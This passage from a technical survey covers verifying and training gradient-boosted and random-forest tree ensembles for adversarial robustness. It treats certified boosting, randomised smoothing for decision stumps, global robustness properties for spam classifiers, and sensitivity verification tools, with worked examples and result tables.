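Robustness concerns only the predicted class. A spam filter's operator may also want to know how far an attacker can shift the score, for example because other software uses it or because the decision threshold may change later. Calzavara and colleagues therefore checked three more properties. Yizheng Chen and colleagues had defined these in 2021 for all inputs at once, but CARVE-GBM checks local versions, each for a given input $x$.

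Some features are *low-cost*, meaning an attacker can change them cheaply and without looking suspicious. The standard deviation of feature $i$ is $\sigma_i$.

- *Local stability*: if only one given low-cost feature changes, to any value at all, the summed score moves by at most $c$ in either direction.
- *Local maximum score decrease*: if only low-cost features change, the summed score falls by at most $\iota^{-1}(c)$. Here $c$ is a probability, and $\iota^{-1}$ converts it to the scale of the summed score.
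- *Local small neighbourhood*: if every feature may change by up to $\varepsilon\sigma_i$, the summed score moves by at most $c\,\varepsilon$ in either direction.

None of these involves the true class or the decision threshold. A hard-voting forest that returns only a class has no score to limit, so the nearest equivalent is requiring the class to stay the same. One could limit the number of votes that change, but a vote count is a poor measure of the forest's confidence. In a boosted model trained with the usual log-loss, a summed score of 3.89 corresponds to a probability of 98%, so a limit on the score has a practical meaning.

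The experiments use $c = 0.98$ for the maximum score decrease, which limits the fall to 3.89. An account with a predicted spam probability of at least 98% therefore keeps a score of at least 0 after any permitted change, so the model still classifies it as spam at a probability cut-off of one half.

The existing algorithm can check the properties. The verifier gives an infinite cost to any change in a feature that the attacker may not touch, then computes the largest total gain $\Gamma$ as before. It does this once with the true class set to $+1$, which gives the largest possible fall, and once with $-1$, which gives the largest possible rise. It then compares each with the limit.

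Training can be less restrictive for two of the properties. Local stability requires the one-tree-per-feature rule only for the feature in question, and the maximum score decrease requires it only for the low-cost features. For the small neighbourhood, thresholds on feature $i$ in different trees must be more than $2\varepsilon\sigma_i$ apart.

Calzavara and colleagues trained a separate model for each property on two Twitter datasets. The spam account dataset has 15 features, 8 of them low-cost, and 4,000 test inputs. The spam link dataset has 25 features, 4 of them low-cost, and 63,401 test inputs. They tuned for the F1 score, which falls when the filter misses spam or flags legitimate items. Brackets show the change in percentage points relative to the best ordinary GBDT.

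| Dataset | Property | Accuracy | F1 score | Time for the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stability | 95% (0) | 95% (−1) | 3 s |
| Accounts | Maximum score decrease | 94% (−1) | 94% (−2) | 1 s |
| Accounts | Small neighbourhood | 93% (−2) | 93% (−3) | 1 s |
| Links | Stability | 97% (−2) | 97% (−2) | 12 s |
| Links | Maximum score decrease | 99% (0) | 98% (−1) | 8 s |
| Links | Small neighbourhood | 99% (0) | 98% (−1) | 4 s |

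Every test input satisfied the property in all six cases. On the links, the large-spread models at first recognised spam poorly, so Calzavara and colleagues also tuned the weight of spam examples in training. They don't describe doing this for the ordinary model, so the true loss of accuracy may be a little larger than the table shows.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the limits are generous enough that an input can satisfy either property and still change class. Stability allows the score to move by 8, enough to take a probability from 98% to 2%. The small-neighbourhood property allows it to move by 5 on the accounts ($\varepsilon = 0.1$, $c = 50$) and 15 on the links ($\varepsilon = 1.5$, $c = 10$).

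The training rule almost guarantees stability because only one tree may test the feature. By the leaf-score formula in the first section, a tree that starts from a probability of one half has leaf scores between $-2$ and $+2$, and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks that range to $\pm 0.2$. If that tree tests the feature, the feature can move the score by at most 0.4. Later trees can have larger leaf scores, but a single tree will seldom move the score by close to 8. The same reasoning applies to the maximum score decrease, since Calzavara and colleagues let the attacker change only one low-cost feature at a time.

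These two properties don't require a large-spread model either. If only one feature changes, the summed score of any tree ensemble is a step function of that feature. A verifier can run the ensemble once in each interval between thresholds and take the highest and lowest sums, which is exact and fast. Calzavara and colleagues give no verification times for ordinary GBDTs because, they say, no existing tool checks these properties directly, but such a tool would be simple to write.

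The small-neighbourhood property is a more demanding test because all the features can change at once and attacks on different trees could conflict. A search such as Veritas, which bounds the sum of leaf scores over a box of inputs, could still be adapted to ordinary models.

### Choosing a budget, and later evidence

As with voting forests, the owner must decide before training how large a budget to expect. The choice between $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ matters less, because all three have the same spacing rule. Training under the $L_0$ rule avoids both choices, but it lowered accuracy by zero to three points in these experiments. Calzavara and colleagues did not measure how robust their $L_0$ models are under the other norms.

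The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of checked inputs, and Calzavara and colleagues leave guarantees for the whole input space to future work.

All the experiments have two classes, which the reviewers list as a concern in the report that Calzavara and colleagues print with their paper. With ten classes, a verifier has to compare the classes' sums, so thresholds would have to be kept apart across the trees of all ten. Each round would add ten trees, leaving less room on each feature for any one tree's thresholds. Nobody has yet measured the effect on accuracy.

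The code is public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later comparison is *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), which measures verification time for ordinary and robustly trained ensembles. It overlooks large-spread training, stating that nobody has designed a training method for low verification time.

In the 2025 comparison, verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted ensembles. In SILVA's 2020 test on electric-motor signals, however, the boosted model took about 50 times as long as a forest of the same nominal size. The 2025 comparison instead used the tree depths and numbers of trees that gave each method the best accuracy and robustness. Verification time in its experiments grew exponentially with model size, so the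 boosted ensembles may have been faster to verify only because they were smaller.

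## Training boosted models that come with a robustness certificate

To make verification fast, the large-spread rule limits where trees may split, and any gain in robustness is a side effect. A training algorithm can instead compute a *certificate* (a bound on what the attacker can achieve) for every training input and choose the splits and leaf scores that improve this bound.

### Minimising the worst loss within the budget

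In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Andriushchenko and Hein build such a certificate into gradient boosting under $L_\infty$. With the true class $y$ written as $+1$ or $-1$ and a threshold of 0, the *margin* $y\hat{T}(x)$ is positive when the model is right. They train with the exponential loss $e^{-y\hat{T}(x)}$, which shrinks as the margin grows. The *robust loss* is the highest loss that the attacker can cause:

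$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le k} e^{-y\hat{T}(x+\delta)} = e^{-G(x)}, \qquad G(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le k} y\hat{T}(x+\delta).$$

The two sides are equal because a lower margin always means a higher loss. Computing the robust loss therefore reduces to finding the lowest margin, which is the verification problem. Training has to solve this problem for every training input at every step.

For stumps this is cheap, because the summed score is a sum of step functions $g_f$, one for each feature $f$. Hence

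$$G(x) = \sum_{f} \min_{|\delta_f| \le k} y\, g_f(x_f + \delta_f).$$

This is exact because $L_\infty$ limits the change to each feature separately. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the time, $O(m \log m)$ per input for $m$ stumps. Stumps A and B from the section on graph search test the same feature. Their exact lowest margin of $+0.3$ gives a robust loss of 0.74, while the stump-by-stump bound of $-1.0$ gives 2.72.

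A deeper tree tests several features together, so its score does not split into one function per feature. Andriushchenko and Hein instead use the tree-by-tree bound for these trees, so the loss they minimise is never lower than the true robust loss.

### One boosting step

To split a leaf, the algorithm looks for the feature, threshold and two leaf scores that most reduce the total robust loss:

1. For each training input, take the lowest margin of the existing ensemble, or the bound on it.
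2. For each feature, try thresholds just outside the attacker's reach from each training input, a little more than $k$ above or below its value.
3. For each threshold, find the best pair of leaf scores. An input more than $k$ away from the threshold stays in its own leaf. An input closer than that counts with whichever leaf is worse for it.
4. Keep the best combination.

Step 3 is a convex problem, so simple numerical methods find its minimum. (With the exact loss for stumps, the step also has to consider earlier stumps on the same feature, because the attacker chooses one value for all of them.)

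This can change which split is chosen. For example, suppose there are ten training inputs, five from each class, and the budget is 0.1. On feature 1, all the negative inputs have the value 0.45 and all the positive ones 0.55. On feature 2, four negative inputs have 0.2 and one has 0.8, while four positive inputs have 0.8 and one has 0.2. Ordinary boosting splits feature 1 at 0.5, which separates the classes perfectly. But the attacker can move every input across that threshold, so any difference between the leaf scores helps the attacker. The lowest possible robust loss with this split is 1 per input, the same as with no stump at all. Splitting feature 2 at 0.5 misclassifies two inputs, but the attacker can't move any input across the threshold. The best leaf scores are then $\pm\ln 2$, about $\pm 0.69$, and the robust loss is 0.8 per input.

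When a deeper tree is grown greedily, a later split in one branch can undo what the algorithm gained in another, because an input near a split can reach leaves on both sides. After growing each tree, Andriushchenko and Hein prune it from the leaves upwards until the bound on the total robust loss is lower than before the tree was added. In the worst case, their method's training time grows with the square of the number of training inputs, whereas XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly.

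### How robust the models become

The 2019 experiments used boosted trees of depth 4 on eight two-class datasets, six of which are in the table. The exact robustness comes from the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. The last column is the share of test inputs that the tree-by-tree bound alone can prove robust.

| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Robustness, ordinary | Accuracy, robust training | Robustness, robust training | Proved by the bound |
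|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% | 19.0% | 99.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 72.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna (genetic sequences), 0.025 | 96.6% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6, 0.3 | 99.6% | 10.4% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Sandals against sneakers, 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 96.4% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Speed signs, 30 against 70, 8/255 | 85.8% | 68.6% | 86.2% | 79.1% | 78.6% |

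Robust training lowers accuracy here by up to about five points, and sometimes not at all. It also makes the crude bound almost exact. On the ordinary model for the digits 2 and 6, the bound proves none of the test images robust, although 10.4% of them are. On the robustly trained model, it misses only 0.3% of the images. Training minimises the bound itself, so a model on which the bound is loose gets a high loss. No theorem guarantees this result, so anyone who needs exact answers for a new model still has to run an exact verifier.

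In the digit models, robustness comes from placing thresholds far from most pixel values. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, with a value of 0 or 1, and the robust model places almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. A budget of 0.3 cannot move a black or white pixel across any of those thresholds, so many trees can use the same informative pixel. Under the large-spread rule, the same budget would require thresholds on a pixel to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could use it. Calzavara and colleagues tested their $L_\infty$ models on this pair of digits only up to a budget of 0.03, where 97% of the images were robust. Robust boosting achieved almost the same figure at a budget of 0.3.

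Computing the robust loss exactly during training made little difference. Andriushchenko and Hein could compute it exactly for stumps, so they compared it with the stump-by-stump bound. Training with the bound took about a quarter as long. On the digits 2 and 6, robustness was 90.9% with the bound and 90.8% with the exact loss. Deeper trees reached 96.2%, so letting trees combine features helped more than computing the loss exactly.

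*Adversarial training*, which adds attacked copies of the inputs to the training data, gave 84.9% robustness on the same digits. An attack found by searching may not be the worst one, so this method can underestimate the robust loss, whereas the bound can only overestimate it.

With all ten digits and trees up to 30 levels deep, the bound proved 87.5% of test images robust at a budget of 0.3, compared with 92.0% for the best neural network in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the boosted model classified only 41.5% of images correctly, so the trees' single-pixel tests were a poor basis for recognising photographs.

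A later comparison, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, treats the budget used in training as a setting to tune. Its results suggest that robustly trained models that take less time to train tend to take longer to verify.

### Certified training for other norms

Under $L_1$ or $L_2$, the lowest margin is no longer a sum of separate minima. In 2020, Wang and colleagues built certified training for these norms on their own verifiers, using the rounded dynamic program for stumps and an extension of clique merging for deeper trees. They describe the method as the first certified defence for tree ensembles under general $L_p$ norms.

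The guarantees were sound but often weak. For the digits 2 and 6 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.8, their stump model was 86.3% accurate but had proofs for only 23.0% of the test images, according to the comparison in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022). The deeper trees did worse.

### Randomised smoothing

Horváth and colleagues start from *randomised smoothing*, a technique that other researchers had developed mainly for neural networks. It wraps a model in a new classifier, which makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on them, and returns the most common class.

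The guarantee follows from the noise. Suppose that each feature receives uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the predicted class. The noisy copies of $x$ fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$, and those of a changed input $z$ fill a shifted cube of the same size. The share of the first cube that lies outside the second is at most $\|z-x\|_1/(2\lambda)$, so $p$ can fall by at most that much. The predicted class keeps its majority as long as

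$$\|z-x\|_1 < 2\lambda\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee covers every $L_1$ change smaller than 1.6. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a guarantee for $L_2$ changes up to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, that limit is 0.64.

The argument works for any model because it uses only the class the model predicts for each noisy copy. For a boosted ensemble, this reintroduces majority voting, with one vote per noisy copy instead of one per tree. A copy with a summed score of $+3$ counts the same toward the certificate as one with $+0.01$.

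For most models, nobody can compute $p$ exactly. The usual procedure samples about 100,000 noisy copies of each input and calculates a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% probability. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and the classifier must abstain when the sample shows no clear majority. Sampling also limits the budget one can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.99993, which caps the $L_2$ guarantee at $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about $4.3\sigma$.

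### Computing the noise exactly for stumps

For an ensemble of stumps, Horváth and colleagues replace the sampling with a calculation. If the noise on different features is independent, the features' contributions to the summed score are also independent. The algorithm goes through the features one by one and keeps a table of every possible total with its probability.

As an example, we can add uniform noise between $-3$ and $3$ to the input $(0,0,0)$ of the three stumps from the first section. The first two features each stay below their threshold of 1.5 with probability 0.75, and the third stays below 2.5 with probability $11/12$.

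| Features included | Possible totals and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | $+0.5$: 0.75; $-0.1$: 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | $+1.0$: 0.563; $+0.4$: 0.375; $-0.2$: 0.063 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $+2.0$: 0.516; $+1.4$: 0.344; $+0.8$: 0.057; $-0.5$: 0.047; $-1.1$: 0.031; $-1.7$: 0.005 |

The positive totals have a combined probability of $11/12$. The formula then gives $6 \times (11/12 - 1/2) = 2.5$, so no $L_1$ change smaller than 2.5 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The original classifier fails only when $x_3$ passes 2.5, so smoothing does not reduce robustness in this case.

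In a large ensemble, the number of different totals could double with every feature. Horváth and colleagues avoid this by rounding the leaf scores to a grid of about 100 steps, so many combinations share the same total. They round when they build the smoothed model, so the certificate applies to the rounded scores the model uses. Certifying about 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6 for an ensemble of more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in total.

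Training also has to take the noise into account. When smoothed with strong noise, stumps trained on clean inputs classified only 26.3% of the breast-cancer test inputs correctly, while stumps trained for the noise classified all of them correctly. To train each stump, Horváth and colleagues calculate the probabilities that noise sends each training input left or right, then use them to choose the split and leaf scores.

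They then adapt boosting in two ways. In the gradient version, each new stump corrects the error at a low percentile of the score distribution instead of the error of the ordinary score. For the input to be robust at the target budget, this percentile must be on the right side of the threshold. The other version trains several smoothed ensembles and combines their predictions by weighted vote. To compute its certificate, they sort the ensembles by guaranteed budget, largest first, and add up the weights until the sum exceeds half the total. This version gave the best results on the image datasets.

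| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy, Wang | Proved robust, Wang | Accuracy, Horváth | Proved robust, Horváth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | $L_1$, 1.0 | 98.5% | 64.2% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | $L_1$, 0.05 | 72.7% | 68.2% | 77.9% | 72.1% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | $L_1$, 1.0 | 92.3% | 66.5% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Sandals against sneakers | $L_2$, 0.4 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 91.0% | 84.5% |
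| MNIST, 2 against 6 | $L_2$, 0.8 | 86.3% | 23.0% | 96.3% | 89.6% |

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which can differ completely from the ensemble inside it, so these gains do not show that smoothing is a better way to verify a given boosted model. With uniform noise and $\lambda = 2$, training on the digits 2 and 6 placed every threshold below $-1$ or above 1.9, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. No clean image crosses such a threshold, so without noise the ensemble gives the same answer for every image. With noise, a white pixel crosses a threshold of 2 a quarter of the time and a black pixel never does, and the smoothed classifier can use that difference. The guarantee therefore applies only if the owner deploys the smoothed classifier.

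The calculation works for stumps because each feature contributes separately. When deeper trees share features, the same noise affects several trees at once, so their scores are no longer independent. In an appendix, Horváth and colleagues extend the method to trees of any depth, as long as no two trees test the same feature. They ran their experiments on stumps only.

That condition is the $L_0$ version of the large-spread rule, so the library that Calzavara and colleagues modified in 2025 already trains suitable ensembles. Smoothing one of them would give exact $L_1$ and $L_2$ guarantees with no need to solve a knapsack problem. Neither paper tests this combination, and the breast-cancer result suggests that an ensemble trained without noise could lose much of its accuracy when smoothed.

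The stump method also handles categorical features, such as occupation, which have no natural distance between their values. It finds the worst effect of changing each one, adds up the largest effects, and shifts the whole score distribution by that amount. On the Adult census data, the smoothed model averaged 77.5% accuracy over the two classes. If the attacker could change one categorical feature and move the numerical ones by up to 0.5 under $L_2$, 53.9% remained provably correct.

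### Properties that hold for every input

Attackers can send inputs unlike any in the test set. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore train models to satisfy properties over the entire input space. (This is Yizheng Chen's group, not the group behind the clique method.)

Ordinary robustness cannot hold everywhere, because a classifier that uses both classes must have inputs close to the boundary between them. The properties therefore limit how the score may change, or protect only confident predictions. Two of them are the global originals of the stability and small-neighbourhood properties in the previous section. The other three are:

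- *Monotonicity*: increasing a given feature never lowers the score, or never raises it.
- *High confidence*: if the model gives an input a probability of at least 98% of being malicious, changing low-cost features cannot make it look harmless.
- *Redundancy*: to overturn such a confident prediction, the attacker must change features from several groups of low-cost features, not just one.

Which features count as low-cost depends on the application. For Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost \$1,598 on average, compared with \$298 for those with longer names. They therefore treated name length as a low-cost feature only for names of five or more characters.

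The model is a *logic ensemble*, which adds up the scores of all the rules that apply to an input. In a detector for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, one rule adds $-1.99$ to the score if the page doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background worker. Every leaf of a boosted tree is such a rule, whose conditions are the ones on the path to the leaf and whose score is the leaf score. Training may later change the conditions, so the rules no longer have to form trees, and several rules from one original tree can apply to the same input.

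### Finding violations and repairing them

To check a property, Chen and colleagues write an integer program much like the one for a single input, but with two copies of the variables, one for an arbitrary input $x$ and one for an altered input $x'$. Further constraints keep the required features equal across the two inputs and require the two scores to violate the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds for every input.

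Training alternates between adding a tree with XGBoost and repairing the enlarged model:

1. Search for a counterexample to each property. If there is none, add the next tree.
2. Work out which rules apply to $x$ and to $x'$, and write the property as a constraint on the sums of their scores.
3. Retrain for one pass through the data, using a smooth approximation of the rules, and adjust the scores so that they satisfy all the constraints collected so far.
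4. Turn the model back into exact rules and return to step 1.

In the paper's example, a page that uses WebAssembly and one worker gets a higher score than the same page with three workers, although more workers should look more suspicious. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores of the rules that apply to the one-worker and three-worker pages, the new constraint is $R_1 \le R_2$.

The repair must end because each constraint refers to two sets of rules and prevents any later counterexample from involving the same two sets. The number of such pairs is finite, although it can be enormous. The algorithm reports failure if the constraints contradict each other, but that cannot happen for these five properties, because setting every score to 0 satisfies them all. The practical risks are that the repair is slow and the resulting model is inaccurate.

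The table shows how much accuracy the models lose on two Twitter datasets. Each cell gives the share of spam the model catches, then the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags.

| Property | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary XGBoost) | 87.0%, 2.3% | 99.0%, 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2%, 3.2% | 96.3%, 3.5% |
| Stability | 86.0%, 2.1% | 92.9%, 3.3% |
| High confidence | 86.1%, 2.6% | 97.6%, 5.4% |
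| Redundancy | 85.5%, 3.2% | not tested |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9%, 2.5% | 97.1%, 2.8% |
| All five | 81.6%, 2.4% | not tested |

Chen and colleagues call the losses moderate. That seems fair for the accounts dataset, but on the links dataset the stable model missed about seven times as much spam as the ordinary one. If monotonicity is the only property needed, XGBoost's built-in option is the better choice on both datasets. On the links dataset, it caught 99.4% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.7% of legitimate links.

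The high-confidence property has a clearer benefit. The repaired model keeps the low-cost features and catches 97.6% of the spam links. Removing those features would stop attackers from exploiting them, but a model of the same size without them caught 79.9%.

The models were also very small, with at most ten trees of depth 5. Even so, the median training time was 29 hours for the accounts and three days for the links, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost. These results therefore provide little evidence about ensembles with hundreds of trees.

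Kumar's 2026 earthquake model is a good candidate for the repair loop. The three specifications that monotone constraints failed to repair require the score to stay below the threshold in a given region, and the loop supports properties of this form. However, the model has 100 trees, and the loop would have to find violations and also prove that none remain.

Other kinds of certificate can add much less computation to training. *CERBO* (2026) trains boosted trees with a certificate for *recourse*, a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a better one by changing some features. With 32,000 training rows from the Adult data, training took 201 seconds, compared with 156 for the earlier method RABIT, and certification took under a millisecond per person. Recourse concerns changes that should succeed, so these times do not apply to proofs that no harmful change exists.

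## Checking whether one feature can change the decision

Properties that must hold for every input, like those in the previous section, can also be used to examine a finished model, for example to check whether a particular feature can change the decision. *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, a set of conference slides by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, gives the example of two loan applicants. Both are 25-year-old men, and they differ only in their spending (55,000 and 50,000), yet the model gives them confident but opposite answers.

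A model is *sensitive* to a set of features $F$ if the input space contains a pair of inputs that agree on every feature outside $F$ but receive clearly different outputs. If $F$ contains gender or race, the pair is evidence of discrimination. If $F$ contains a feature that is easy to fake, the pair shows what an attacker could change. Sensitivity to a feature that ought to matter, such as income, is not a fault.

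Robustness limits how much a given input can change, whereas sensitivity considers every possible input and lets the features in $F$ take any values. For a given input and a single feature, checking sensitivity is as easy as checking local stability. It is harder when the input is not given, because the other features can take any values as long as they are the same in both inputs.

### A gap in the score

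*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) requires a minimum gap between the model's outputs before and after a feature changes. In its example, a small model recommends television shows. Changing one feature moves the predicted probability from 25% to 67%, while changing another moves it from almost 100% to almost 0%. Both changes flip the class, but the second can do much more harm.

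Writing $\sigma$ for the sigmoid and $g$ for the gap, they look for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that agree outside $F$ and satisfy

$$\sigma(\hat{T}(x)) \ge 0.5 + g, \qquad \sigma(\hat{T}(x')) \le 0.5 - g.$$

On the scale of the summed score, this means $\hat{T}(x) \ge b$ and $\hat{T}(x') \le -b$, where $b = \ln\frac{0.5+g}{0.5-g}$. Most experiments use $g = 0.15$, so the probability has to go from at least 65% to at most 35%, and $b$ is about 0.62.

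The three stumps from the first section show how the answer can depend on the other features. This table lists every possible summed score, with the decision threshold at 0:

| The first two features | $x_3 \le 2.5$ | $x_3 > 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both at most 1.5 | $+2.0$ | $-0.5$ |
| One of them above 1.5 | $+1.4$ | $-1.1$ |
| Both above 1.5 | $+0.8$ | $-1.7$ |

If the other features stay at 0, raising $x_3$ lowers the sum from 2.0 to $-0.5$ and changes the decision. Raising $x_1$ lowers it only to 1.4, so the decision stays the same.

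Over all inputs, the ensemble is still insensitive to $x_1$, and even to $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, because each column of the table has only one sign. It is sensitive to $x_3$, but with a gap of 0.15, the pair at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ does not count because $-0.5$ is not low enough. The search has to move to the second row, where the sums are $+1.4$ and $-1.1$.

The local and global answers can also differ. With a decision threshold of 1.0, $x_1$ cannot change the decision while the other features are 0. But if $x_2$ is above 1.5 and $x_3$ is at most 2.5, raising $x_1$ lowers the sum from 1.4 to 0.8, which changes the class. In the voting forest with the same splits, no single feature can change the decision when the others are 0. Each feature can change it for some values of the others, because its tree decides the majority whenever the other two trees disagree.

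### Hardness for a single feature

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete even when $F$ contains a single feature. As in the proof for robustness, they build one tree per clause of a 3-SAT formula, and the sum is positive only when every clause is true. They also add a new variable and a clause that is true exactly when that variable is true, so setting the variable to false always makes the sum negative. The ensemble is sensitive to this variable exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

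These trees have depth 3, which left open whether the problem is easier for shallower trees. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that it is hard even for stumps, by a reduction from subset sum. Each number $u_i$ gets its own yes-or-no feature and a stump that returns $u_i$ or 0. Another stump tests the feature under examination and returns $-B-0.5$ or $-B+0.5$, where $B$ is the target sum. Changing that feature moves the total score by only 1, so it changes the class exactly when the chosen numbers add up to $B$.

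With the numbers 3, 4 and 6 and the target 9, choosing 3 and 6 gives summed leaf scores of $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. With the target 8, the nearest totals are 7 and 9, both too far away for the last stump to change the decision.

Each feature belongs to a single stump, as in the earlier proof from subset sum, so training under the large-spread rule cannot make sensitivity easy to verify. The rule concerns small changes, but here the shared features may have any values. If an odd number of these stumps cast equal votes, the question would be trivial, because the shared features could always be set so that the other stumps split evenly.

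Varshney and colleagues also identify an easy case, where the trees are stumps and only a few features lie outside $F$. A verifier can try every combination of intervals for those few features. For each combination, it adds up the highest contributions of the features in $F$, and separately the lowest, because those features can vary independently.

### Turning real scores into whole numbers

SensPB, the tool that Ahmad and colleagues built, encodes the question as *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, which restrict weighted sums of yes-or-no variables with whole-number weights. The encoding has two copies of these variables, one for each input.

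1. One variable for each threshold states whether the feature lies below it, with the same ordering constraints as in the integer program for robustness.
2. For every feature outside $F$, the threshold variables of the two copies must be equal.
3. One variable for each node states whether the input visits it. The input visits every root, and from each visited node it goes to the child that the threshold variable selects.
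4. The sum over the visited leaves must be at least $b$ in the first copy and at most $-b$ in the second.

Step 4 involves real numbers, so the tool multiplies the leaf scores by a precision setting $\alpha$ and rounds them. Write $s_\ell$ for the score of leaf $\ell$, and $t_\ell$ and $t'_\ell$ for its variables in the two copies. The constraints are

$$\sum_{\ell} t_\ell \lceil \alpha s_\ell \rceil \ge \lfloor \alpha b \rfloor, \qquad \sum_{\ell} t'_\ell \lfloor \alpha s_\ell \rfloor \le \lceil -\alpha b \rceil.$$

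The rounding makes a pair easier to find, so if the solver finds none, the model is certainly not sensitive. If it does find a pair, each of the two sums may miss the required value by up to $(m+1)/\alpha$ for $m$ trees.

With $\alpha = 1$, this rounding causes a false alarm in the three-stump example. When $x_2$ is low and $x_3$ is high, the true sum is $-0.5$ for low $x_1$ and $-1.1$ for high $x_1$, both negative. The rounded sums are $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and $-1 + 0 - 2 = -3$, so $x_1$ appears to change the class. With $\alpha = 30$, every leaf score becomes a whole number and the false alarm disappears.

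Ahmad and colleagues set $\alpha$ to ten times the number of trees, which keeps the error near 0.1, so a pair reported for a gap of 0.15 might reach only about 63% and 37%. They prove that a large enough $\alpha$ removes the error. Greater precision seems to add little running time, which stayed between 15 and 23 seconds on the ijcnn1 benchmark as $\alpha$ went from 100 to a million.

A larger gap leaves fewer pairs to find. The gap affected the time much more on that benchmark, where the time rose from 16 seconds at $g = 0.15$ to 1,100 seconds at $g = 0.4$.

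They leave hard-voting forests to future work, but the encoding would apply directly to these forests. Votes of $+1$ and $-1$ are whole numbers, so the encoding would not need the precision setting.

### The speed of the pseudo-Boolean solver

The experiments used XGBoost models from Chen and colleagues' 2019 study of clique merging and models newly trained on synthetic data. The table gives average times per feature, with a limit of one hour. The second method gives the Z3 solver a direct logical formula, and the third uses Veritas to find the two inputs whose outputs differ most.

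| Model | Trees | SensPB | Direct formula | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust training | 4 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 20 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| cod-rna, ordinary training | 80 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, two digits, robust training | 50 | 14.9 s | timeout | timeout |
| HIGGS, ordinary training | 100 | 1,188 s | timeout | timeout |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 16.5 s | timeout | not reported |

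On the diabetes and cod-rna models, SensPB was 10 to 13 times faster than the direct formula. Both use Z3, so the speedup comes from the encoding. SensPB timed out for some features of the HIGGS model. The comparison with Veritas is less fair, because finding the largest difference is harder than finding one pair that is far enough apart. On the small breast-cancer model, Veritas found a difference at least as good for 82% of the features.

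SensPB found that the cod-rna model was sensitive to all eight of its features and the ijcnn1 model to all 23, but it found no pair for any of the ten pixels tested in the digit model. The ordinary breast cancer model was sensitive to four of its 11 features, and the robustly trained model was sensitive to two.

Ahmad and colleagues did not time the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, because Veritas had already beaten it at checking robustness. Varshney and colleagues adapted that program to pairs of inputs and then sped it up with three additions:

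- If no split on the path to a leaf tests a feature in $F$, both inputs reach that leaf or neither does.
- The remaining leaves must therefore account for the whole difference between the two sums, which is at least $2b$.
- The solver maximises the difference between the two sums, although any large enough difference would do.

The first two follow from the existing constraints once every variable is 0 or 1, so they exclude no valid pair. They help the solver detect early that a feature has too little influence. In the three-stump example, only the leaves of tree 1 depend on $x_1$, and their scores differ by 0.6. A gap of 0.15 requires a difference of 1.24, so the solver can rule out $x_1$ without considering trees 2 and 3.

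On 1,290 tests with two-class models, the resulting tool, SViM, never reached the one-hour limit, while SensPB timed out 205 times and the plain integer program 153 times. SViM was on average about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as the plain program. It also handles models with more than two classes. On 538 tests with such models, it was about 15 times as fast as the plain program, which timed out on 256 of them.

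The paper's abstract mentions ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, but no listed model has both. The models with 800 trees were trained with a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the models of depth 8 have 60 trees.

### Whether a counterexample far from the data matters

A solver may return a pair of inputs that would never occur in practice. Varshney and colleagues show two images that a digit classifier labels as a 3 and an 8, although both are meaningless blobs. They consider such pairs weak evidence of sensitivity. In a second pair, the first image looks like a real 3. Changing 20 pixels makes the model label it as an 8, although it still looks like a 3.

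Boosting makes the first kind of pair likely because each new tree corrects the summed score only at the training inputs. Training does not check the sum for a combination of leaves that contains no training input, and a large ensemble has far more such combinations than it has training inputs.

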